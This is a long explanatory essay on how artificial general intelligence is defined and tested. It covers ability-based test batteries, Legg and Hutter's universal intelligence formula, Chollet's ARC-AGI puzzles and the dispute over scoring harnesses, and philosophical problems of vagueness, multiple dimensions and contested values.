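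Burnell and colleagues think the distinction between short-term and long-term memory may describe human brains but not AI systems, so they would test how well a system keeps track of information over time. A model might do well on such a test by rereading a complete record of its past before every answer, without storing anything the way a person does.

### Tools in place of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. One is to put everything a model might need, such as all the code for a program, into its context window, the text it can take in at once. This uses working memory in place of long-term memory. Another is to connect the model to a search tool so that it can look up facts it might otherwise get wrong.

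They object that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that document search can't replace a memory that changes as the system learns about its users and its work. People who mistake these workarounds for real breadth of ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

One reply is that people use tools too. An engineer who looks up the strength of steel is still an engineer, and the customer cares whether the bridge stands up. Astra's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that kept its earlier reasoning suggests that software around a model can supply some of the memory it lacks. But the games in that test are short compared with a job, so the result doesn't show that software could supply the memory a job requires.

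Allowing tools would not have made GPT-5 an AGI. If it had received all 10 points for memory storage by using a notes file and all 4 for avoiding hallucinations by using a search tool, its total would have risen from 57% to 71%, still well short of 100% because of its weaknesses in vision, hearing and speed. But a later system without those weaknesses might reach 100% only if tools were allowed.

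Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. They also point out that a history test with internet access measures search rather than memory. At the least, they say, the humans in the comparison should have the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but it still doesn't show what the system remembers.

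Which approach is better depends on what the tester wants to know. A researcher trying to fix a model's memory has to test it without a search tool. An employer could tell the system how a client likes invoices laid out, then check a month later whether it applies the instruction to an unusual order. If it reliably does, the employer has little reason to care whether it remembered the instruction or read it in its notes.

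### Google DeepMind's list

The framework from Burnell and colleagues uses a different set of ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

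The CHC-based test scores general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics separately, and together they account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge as part of memory and divide language between perception and generation. If the abilities on their list were weighted equally and added up, a model that is strongest in knowledge, literacy and mathematics would probably score lower than on the CHC-based test. However, they don't propose a total, and recommend a profile that shows where the system ranks among people on each ability.

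The procedure has three stages. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions, and work out what share of the sample the system beats. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. Testers should also report how uncertain each score is, partly because a model can give very different answers to the same question.

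Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests, including the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people, a weakness the human sample addresses. In the CHC-based test, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from merely having a degree. A graduate who has forgotten calculus would presumably score below 100%.

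Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person on all ten abilities as likely to do well in many real situations. Few people could match such a system, even though the standard is based on a human sample. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would be.

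Nobody can yet apply the whole procedure, because good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they also launched a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests. They set no pass mark for AGI, but they say that lagging behind people on even one ability would show that a system lacks human generality, and that a system scoring in the 99th percentile on all ten would still need further scrutiny.

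Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at a score of 100%, but they don't claim that reaching it has any particular consequence. They say the score doesn't directly predict automation, and they list other kinds of AI, including one that could engineer a pandemic pathogen, that might arrive before or after AGI.

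## Definitions based on learning new skills

Task lists and ability profiles record what a system can already do. Some researchers prefer to measure how well it handles new problems, since a machine can store a great deal of knowledge and still fail when the problem changes. The most ambitious attempt was *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter sought a formal definition that would cover human intelligence and every other possible kind.

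### Universal intelligence

In words, their definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu)$$

Here π (pi) is the agent, which chooses the actions. An environment, μ (mu), responds to each action with an observation and a reward, like the picture and points in a video game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

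Consider two toy environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, the left button always gives a reward. In the second, the left button gives a reward on prime-numbered presses (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on), and the right button gives one on all other presses. The second environment needs a longer program because it has to test for primes. If the shortest programs were 3 bits and 8 bits long (real ones would be longer), the weights would be 1/8 and 1/256, so the simpler environment would count 32 times as much.

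| Agent | Reward in the left-button game | Reward in the prime game | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always presses left | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.126 |
| Learns by trial and error | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.091 |

The agent that never learns scores higher because its habit suits the simple game. But the full sum also includes a mirror-image game in which the right button always gives the reward. If that game's program is also 3 bits long, the agent that never learns earns nothing there and the learner earns 0.7 again, which brings their totals to 0.126 and 0.179 respectively. Over a wide range of environments, an agent does well by learning what is rewarded in each one.

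Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection has some merit. A doctor with only half of a patient's records may find many explanations that fit them, and the simplest could easily be wrong.

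Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because confirming K(μ) means ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without producing an answer. Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. A long search can keep improving the estimate, but the searcher can't know how far off it is. For this reason, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". They built a prototype test that tries agents on a random sample of programs.

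The result also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. In a language with a very short command for testing primes, the prime game might take 3 bits and the left-button game 8. For those two games, the agent that always presses left would then score 0.029 and the learner 0.115, reversing their order. Any general-purpose language can imitate another with a translation program of fixed length, which limits how far the weights can shift, but a 1,000-bit translator could still change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

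Even with an agreed language, the formula only ranks agents. The top-ranked agent is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter that would need unlimited computing power. People rank somewhere below it, but nobody knows where. They would probably do badly in many of the environments, since a randomly chosen program rarely resembles anything in human life. To set an AGI threshold using Υ, someone would have to pick a human, estimate that person's score and use it as the cutoff. This would bring back the comparison with humans that Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid.

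### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, kept the emphasis on unfamiliar tasks but dropped the universal scope. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with humans and give it similar basic knowledge to start from. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills within that range. Measuring this requires accounting for the system's *priors* (the knowledge it had before it started learning), its *experience* (the data or practice it received) and how far the new tasks differ from those it has practised.

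If two players reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, though they are equally skilled. But if the first player's designer had written the winning strategy in advance, the designer would deserve the credit. For the same reason, a high score achieved with enormous amounts of training data is weak evidence of a system's intelligence. With enough data, a developer could make a system skilled at almost any chosen task, even if it could not do the next one.

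As Aguilera Briones points out, a developer can't easily satisfy this definition by adding more training data. But outsiders can't easily apply it to a commercial language model, because companies don't publish all their training data. Chollet's solution was to set puzzles on which earlier practice should be of little use.

### The ARC-AGI tests

A puzzle in the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", and then one more "before". The solver has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after". For example, loose squares in every pair might fall until they land on a coloured bar. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone picks up in childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules.

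Language models now score highly on both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. However, high scores may not mean what Chollet intended. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that leading models' reasoning still depended on how well their training had covered the relevant knowledge, and that this had led to new forms of contamination, in which a model benefits from earlier exposure to a test or similar material.

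ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of games instead of fixed puzzles. The system being tested receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to explore, form a model of how the game works, work out what counts as winning and plan its moves. Untrained people solved all 135 games between them, though no single person necessarily solved them all.

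The scoring penalises wasted actions but not thinking between them. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the system needed, and squares the result. A system that takes 100 actions where a human takes 10 gets 1%. The score is capped at 100%, even if the system needs fewer actions than the human.

Sources differ on the human standard for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it in March as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median player among those who finished the level, based on tests of about 500 members of the public. If the second-best player took 12 actions and the median player took 20, a system that took 20 actions would score 36% by the first standard and 100% by the second.

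| Model | Reported in | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

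The December figures are less certain than the rest. They come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site. A press release from the winners of that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms the date and the contest results but doesn't mention these models.

Developers could also have prepared for the games, whose format was public from March. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But The Decoder reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Aguilera Briones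 raises the broader worry that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

Counting moves measures only the experience a system gains during the game. Astra, with the adapter, used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. This is strong evidence that it learns these games quickly once they begin, and it surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people. But the count doesn't show how much of that speed came from earlier practice on similar games. Human players also bring years of experience to the test, so a full comparison on Chollet's terms would have to account for the prior experience of both.

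A system that is efficient in moves can still cost more than human players. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is about $171 per game even if it covered all 110 games outside the public set.

### The dispute over harnesses

Astra's two scores came from the same model on the same day, under different harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries over only the notes the model chose to write from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of the game record when it gets too long. A person playing under the standard conditions would forget their reasoning after every move and have to continue from their notes.

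The choice of harness made more difference than the model's reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score on the standard harness at maximum effort. When Astra solved a game on both harnesses at the same effort setting, it was about 3.7 times faster on the adapter.

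OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published in July 2026, showed that retained reasoning and condensed histories greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new score, 38.3%, with Sol's official 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI reported a tripling, probably because it used the public games, on which Sol had scored 13.3% according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If so, 38.3% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2% on the private games.

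Chollet responded by distinguishing general software from software written for the test. Any customer can use settings such as OpenAI's for any task, so he considers them fair as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark. In a trial with Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness built by hand for one known game and scored 97.1% on that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

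Some harnesses are harder to classify. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games with Claude models that scored far lower without the harness. The method is general in principle, but its designers chose it with these games in mind. When a weak first attempt led to a second, they kept the better score. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result.

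All these figures, including those from the standard harness, therefore measure a model together with some software. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing an AI system with people, because people keep their memories between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. This is a good reason not to rank companies by adapter scores, but it has little bearing on what Astra can do when a customer runs it with the adapter.

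### A necessary test

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this after Astra scored 99.9%, while OpenAI's president was suggesting that the model might be AGI. The test's games are closed worlds in which the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Most skills that people learn, such as nursing or running a shop, involve less predictable situations.

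Passing is therefore at most a necessary condition for AGI, so a test of this kind can refute a claim to AGI but not confirm one. Astra's results in September didn't clearly refute such a claim. It fell short on the standard harness, where ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed, but solved the same games almost perfectly on the adapter.

Several necessary tests can together be sufficient if the list is complete, as with the written exams and flight test required of a pilot. ARC Prize keeps extending its list. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Someone could declare AGI once nobody can devise another test that ordinary people pass and machines fail. That standard is sensible, but it depends on the ingenuity of the test writers, who might overlook a gap. Ordinary people must also be able to pass a test of invention,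 or a machine's failure wouldn't show that it falls short of them.

How fast a system learns matters for safety. Testers may find that a system can't do something dangerous, but if it learns quickly, their finding might be out of date within days. This risk increases gradually with learning speed and doesn't jump when a system learns as fast as a person.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would drop human-like generality as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They agree with Chollet that learning is important but object to calling human abilities general. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking and planning, and left them poor at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly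 compared with ordinary chess programs, and people think of him as good because they compare him with other people.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It need not do everything at once, and they would measure it by how quickly it adapts to a new task. Because energy and computing power are limited, they expect specialised systems to outperform those that spread their resources over unrelated work.

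They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is weaker support than it looks because it treats all conceivable problems as equally important, including ones with no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people care about share a lot of structure. A system that learns to read can use that skill in both law and medicine, so some of its effort in one field also helps in the other.

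Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People do have these limits, but "general" rarely means "unlimited". The word still distinguishes a general store from a shoe shop, even though a general store doesn't sell everything.

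SAI would not be a clearer threshold than the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise that definition because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks, but testing for SAI would also require someone to list the "important" tasks and say how fast a system must learn them.

They attribute another defence of the human standard to Hendrycks and colleagues and to Morris and colleagues: humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone has. This example shows that a single kind of mind can learn to farm, do surgery and prove theorems, which gives researchers something definite to compare a machine with. One example can still mislead, just as an engineer who had seen only birds might think that flight requires feathers. Calling the goal "human-level breadth" would answer the charge of inconsistency, though researchers would still have to decide which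 humans and which skills to include.

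## Why a single cut-off is hard to fix

Two people can agree about every one of a machine's test results and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. They may mean different things by the term, or mean the same thing but have a borderline case. They may combine the machine's strengths and weaknesses differently, or care about different things. These four problems have different remedies, but people often treat them as one.

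| Problem | Example of a dispute | Would more evidence settle it? | Would a stipulated definition settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity (several meanings) | One person requires physical skills and the other doesn't | No | Yes, among people who adopt it |
| Vagueness (one meaning with borderline cases) | Both require "a broad range" of mental tasks, and the machine does about two-thirds of them | Only if the testing is incomplete | Yes, but the exact line would be arbitrary |
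| Many dimensions | The machine is excellent at mathematics and has no long-term memory | Partly, by showing which weaknesses matter for a particular use | Yes, but someone has to choose how to combine the scores |
| Values | One person cares most about economic output and the other about care for the sick | Rarely | It can settle which rule applies, but not whether the rule is a good one |

### Ambiguity

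*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives "harmful" as an example of an ambiguous word, since it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. "Tall" has one meaning but is vague, because there is no exact height at which it starts to apply. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Even if everyone agrees that "harmful" means emotionally harmful, they can still disagree about whether a rude remark qualifies.

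People use "AGI" to mean different things. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means OpenAI's o3 model with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. If they argued about when AGI will arrive, no test result would settle it, because they would still disagree about what the term means.

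A speaker can remove ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, but only for people who hear the explanation. *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that when scientists give a familiar word a narrow new definition, most people still understand it in the old sense. For example, if a robot met a definition of sentience by recognising itself in a mirror, many people reading the news would think it had feelings.

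Toner also explains why the ambiguity used to matter less. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, machines might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But because AI's abilities are uneven, it could meet one definition many years before another.

### Vagueness and the sorites argument

Suppose everyone agrees that an AGI is a machine that can do a broad range of the mental tasks people can do, and they draw up a list of 10,000 such tasks. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, then goes as follows:

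1. A system that can do none of the tasks is not an AGI.
2. If a system that can do some number of the tasks is not an AGI, mastering one more does not make it one.
3. Therefore, a system that can do all 10,000 tasks is not an AGI.

The first premise is true and the second seems plausible, but the conclusion is absurd. The argument also works in reverse. If losing the ability to do one task never stops a system from being an AGI, then a system that can do nothing is an AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a version in which no single day ends childhood, so a hundred-year-old is still a child. In ordinary logic, rejecting the second premise means accepting that some exact number of tasks, perhaps 7,412, makes a system an AGI, which also seems odd.

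*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) lists three responses that are popular among philosophers. According to the epistemic theory, there is an exact number but nobody can know it. According to the degree theory, "this system is an AGI" becomes slightly truer with each task, so the second premise is almost true at each step and the small errors add up. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable place to draw the line. If these ran from 6,000 to 9,000 tasks, a system that did 5,000 would definitely not be an AGI, one that did 9,500 definitely would be, and one that did 7,000 would have no definite status.

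None of these theories gives a regulator a usable cut-off. Adding an official "borderline" category doesn't help much either, because its edges are also blurred. Twilight, for example, separates day from night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins.

The best reply to the sorites argument is that AGI, like baldness, can still have clear cases. Picasso was clearly bald, as Varzi points out in *Vagueness* (2003). On the definition above, a chess program is clearly not an AGI, and a machine that can do all 10,000 tasks clearly is. Laws depend on vague words too. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on the account of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described legal concepts as having a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". Courts can easily apply a concept to cases in its core, but the machines that people most want to classify are in the penumbra of AGI.

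Whether more evidence would help depends on the kind of borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, then consult other charts if she is still unsure. If no possible method could settle the question, the doubt comes from the concept of obesity itself. Similarly, a system may be a doubtful case of AGI only because nobody has tried it on projects that last for months. If testers had tried it on every task and people were still unsure whether it was AGI, more testing wouldn't help.

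Researchers might still find a clear cut-off, however. A zoologist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the ribs, even though the question sounds unanswerable. If systems that could keep learning from experience suddenly became able to do most jobs, the ability to keep learning would be a natural place to draw the line.

Stipulating a cut-off removes the vagueness but changes the meaning of the term. For example, it is unclear whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Someone could settle this by declaring that "decapitate" means "remove a head", but that would be a decision about how to use the word and would reveal nothing new about the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests judging such decisions by how simple and useful they are and how well they preserve the clear cases. By that standard, a cut-off at 8,000 tasks would be far better than one at 200.

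The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, since one vague word corresponds to many more-precise meanings. Even on that view, choosing between rival meanings of AGI differs in practice from choosing an exact cut-off, because many people will defend their preferred meaning but nobody is committed to 8,000 tasks over 8,001.

### Driving to the Bay Area

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. People leaving Chicago can agree to head west. By the time they pass Vallejo, one passenger may think they have arrived, while another is waiting for the Golden Gate Bridge and a third for San Jose. Their disagreement doesn't mean that the Bay Area is imaginary or that they drove the wrong way.

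*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument by comparing AGI to a holiday in New York. Travellers can buy plane tickets before deciding whether they mean the state or the city, or which Broadway show they want to see, but they have to choose as the trip gets closer. The post concludes that people argue so much about whether AGI has arrived because it is very close.

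Hardly anyone would call Deep Blue an AGI, but serious people now disagree about whether existing models qualify. This suggests that those models are close to the line on some definitions, though they could be a long way from it on others. One commenter objects that people also disagree about what the Second Coming would look like, and this doesn't mean that it is upon us. Disagreement alone is weak evidence, but a new disagreement about particular machines is better evidence than a permanent disagreement about an idea.

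Toner uses almost the same image to argue for dropping the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when systems much more capable than the narrow ones of the early 2000s were still far off. Now that the best systems have met some definitions and not others, she thinks it mostly causes confusion. Her conclusion is compatible with Irving's comparison, since a vague term can indicate a distant goal but can't settle whether it has been reached. Irving's comparison may understate how far apart the definitions are, though. Vallejo and San Jose are less than two hours apart by car, but a machine that can do most paid work may be nowhere near consciousness.

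### Many dimensions and one number

Even exact scores for every ability may not produce a clear ranking, for example if system A scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities and system B scores 60 on all three.

| Way of combining the scores | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average | 63 | 60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 60 | B |
| Fourati's coherence score | 43 | 60 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | B |

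Only A would qualify if AGI required an average of 62, and only B would qualify if it required at least 50 on every ability. The same problem affects real systems. Fourati, for example, calculated very different totals for GPT-5.

Changing the weights can also reverse the result. An ordinary average gives the third ability a third of the weight, and A ranks higher. If that weight rises above 37.5%, B ranks higher. These methods conflict only when each system is better than the other at something.

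Every score here is known, so the difficulty isn't vagueness, and measuring the abilities more precisely wouldn't remove it. But evidence about a particular use can help. Suppose the scores are success rates at three kinds of task: 90%, 90% and 10% for A, and 60% on each for B. In an office where these tasks arrive separately and equally often, A completes about 63 out of every 100 and B completes 60. In an office where every job requires all three tasks, and success at one doesn't affect the others, A completes only about 8 jobs out of 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B completes about 22.

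The average therefore predicts which system does better in the first office, and the geometric mean predicts it in the second. A manager could use a trial to find out which kind of office she has, but no trial could determine which kind represents "general" intelligence.

Taking the minimum prevents high scores from masking a serious weakness, but it misses almost all progress. If A improved from 90 to 100 on both of its strong abilities, its minimum would still be 10. Fourati rejects the minimum for this reason.

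### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove that no machine can be an AGI in an absolute sense. In this framework, a claim to AGI has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, time, practice and tools. An AGI must then satisfy nine conditions. The main one is breadth:

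$$P_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here τ (tau) is a task drawn at random from μ (mu), the distribution that sets how often each task comes up. Π is how well the agent A performs the task within the budget B, θ (theta) is the pass mark, and δ (delta) is the share of tasks the agent may fail. If δ is 5%, the agent must pass at least 95% of the time. The other conditions cover learning, transfer between tasks, combining skills, robustness, pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own confidence and obeying constraints.

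Majumdar first argues that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. Similarly, a linguist would pass an exam on French and fail one on welding. The result is true but unsurprising, though it is a fair criticism of people who claim AGI without saying which tasks they mean.

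A second result is supposed to show that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI, but the proof requires a change larger than δ. If the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of tasks, one that fails 2% is still an AGI after a change that moves up to 3% of the weight onto tasks it fails. A tiny change can disqualify only an agent at the limit.

Majumdar also shows that if the tasks can be weighted in any way, an agent's lowest possible average equals its lowest score on any task, which is 10 for system A above. Majumdar concludes that average performance can define AGI only if the weights are restricted. But an agent that reaches the pass mark on every task also reaches it on average, whatever the weights. An agent with the full marks that Hendrycks and colleagues require would therefore pass under any weighting.

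Two other results give testers less to worry about than Majumdar suggests:

- On transfer, the theorem limits the average gap between an agent's score on the tasks it practised and its expected score on new tasks of the same kind. The gap shrinks as the agent practises more tasks, and it is small if the agent has retained little about the particular tasks it practised. This makes practice scores more trustworthy, though Majumdar draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It also doesn't cover transfer to different kinds of task.
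- On robustness, Majumdar argues that an agent fails if some change, such as rewording the tasks, makes it do noticeably worse on any share of them. The proof assumes that 1 is no greater than 1 − δ, which is false whenever δ is above zero. If rewording harms performance on 1% of tasks and the definition allows 5%, the agent passes that check.

Majumdar claims that no computer program can correctly certify AGI in every case, even if the program is the AGI itself. The proof uses Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a particular property. But the theorem applies to programs with no limit on their running time, and Majumdar's agents have a fixed budget. If a test has 10,000 tasks with an hour for each, an examiner can finish it within 10,000 hours.

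An examiner can't run every task in an infinite family but can test a random sample. An agent that fails 10% of tasks has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing 100 random tasks in a row. Agents very close to the pass mark would still be hard to classify, as in any exam.

Majumdar infers that a date for AGI is meaningless unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and the standard. That is good advice, but it follows from the definition of AGI and doesn't need Rice's theorem. Majumdar also says that a system can't safely base its own improvement on certifying that its successors are AGIs. In practice, a developer needs good evidence about whether a particular new model is better, not a procedure that works for every possible program.

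### Disagreement about values

Someone still has to choose the tasks and weights, and that choice depends partly on what they value. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts whose proper use even competent speakers dispute endlessly. Art, justice and democracy are standard examples. Calling a government democratic both describes and praises it. Democracy also has several parts, such as elections, free speech and equality, and people who rank them differently will disagree about which governments count as democratic.

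Gallie thought the rivals must also share an exemplar, or they would be using the same word for different things. For AGI, the obvious exemplar is the human mind.

Aguilera Briones finds that "general intelligence" has several of Gallie's features, including that it is a term of praise, has many parts and is revised when new cases appear. Computer chess prompted one such revision. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that once a machine acquires an ability, people downgrade that ability to mere mechanism to protect humanity's special status. A more innocent explanation may be that people had expected only a generally intelligent machine to play great chess, and Deep Blue showed that they were wrong.

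Evidence can correct mistakes like that one, though it can't settle whether nursing should count for more than proving theorems. A legislator can stipulate an answer, but people can still dispute the choice. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find in *Unsocial Intelligence* that existing definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) draw a practical conclusion from this in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps a field can fall into when choosing its goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

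They call the first the *illusion of consensus*, in which a shared word makes people think they share a goal. Toner's three speakers show how easily this happens. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues kept the word and avoided the trap by setting out the disagreements between earlier definitions.

*Supercharging bad science* refers to the way vague goals make claims hard to refute. For example, one group of researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word usually used for a human faculty. The best reply is that such faults are common throughout machine learning, and that the pursuit of AGI has also produced tests that machines can clearly fail, such as ARC-AGI-3. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that the ARC tests only encourage another race for high scores.

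Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they treat a political or ethical choice as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example. A defender could reply that Legg and Hutter state their weights openly, and that people can apply a measure impartially even if values influenced its design. Body mass index, for example, reflects a view about health, but two nurses who weigh and measure the same patient will get the same number.

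In a *goal lottery*, a field adopts a goal of little merit because of luck or money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put OpenAI's economic definition in this category. But a goal that gained support through luck or money may still be a good one. By their own account, researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, for decades for bad reasons, and returned to it partly because suitable hardware happened to be available.

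*Generality debt* builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its ability to handle tasks it never saw in training. They cite the argument that engineers can't easily test a product that is supposed to work everywhere under normal operating conditions. But flexible tools are valuable partly because their makers don't have to foresee every use, just as nobody designed the first computers for spreadsheets. A hospital would still have to test a general system on its own patients' records before relying on it.

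The last trap Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, *normalized exclusion*, is that a few companies set goals that affect everyone, with little input from other communities and disciplines. A major cause is the cost of computing power, which would remain if the companies renamed their goal. The researchers accept that this inequality exists throughout AI research, but they think the goal of AGI makes it worse by encouraging enormous scale and the idea that one model can replace the experts in every field.

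They propose that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them. They admit they can't rule out that better definitions of AGI could avoid the traps. But they argue that people usually want AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now has so many utopian and dystopian associations that careful definitions can't contain them.

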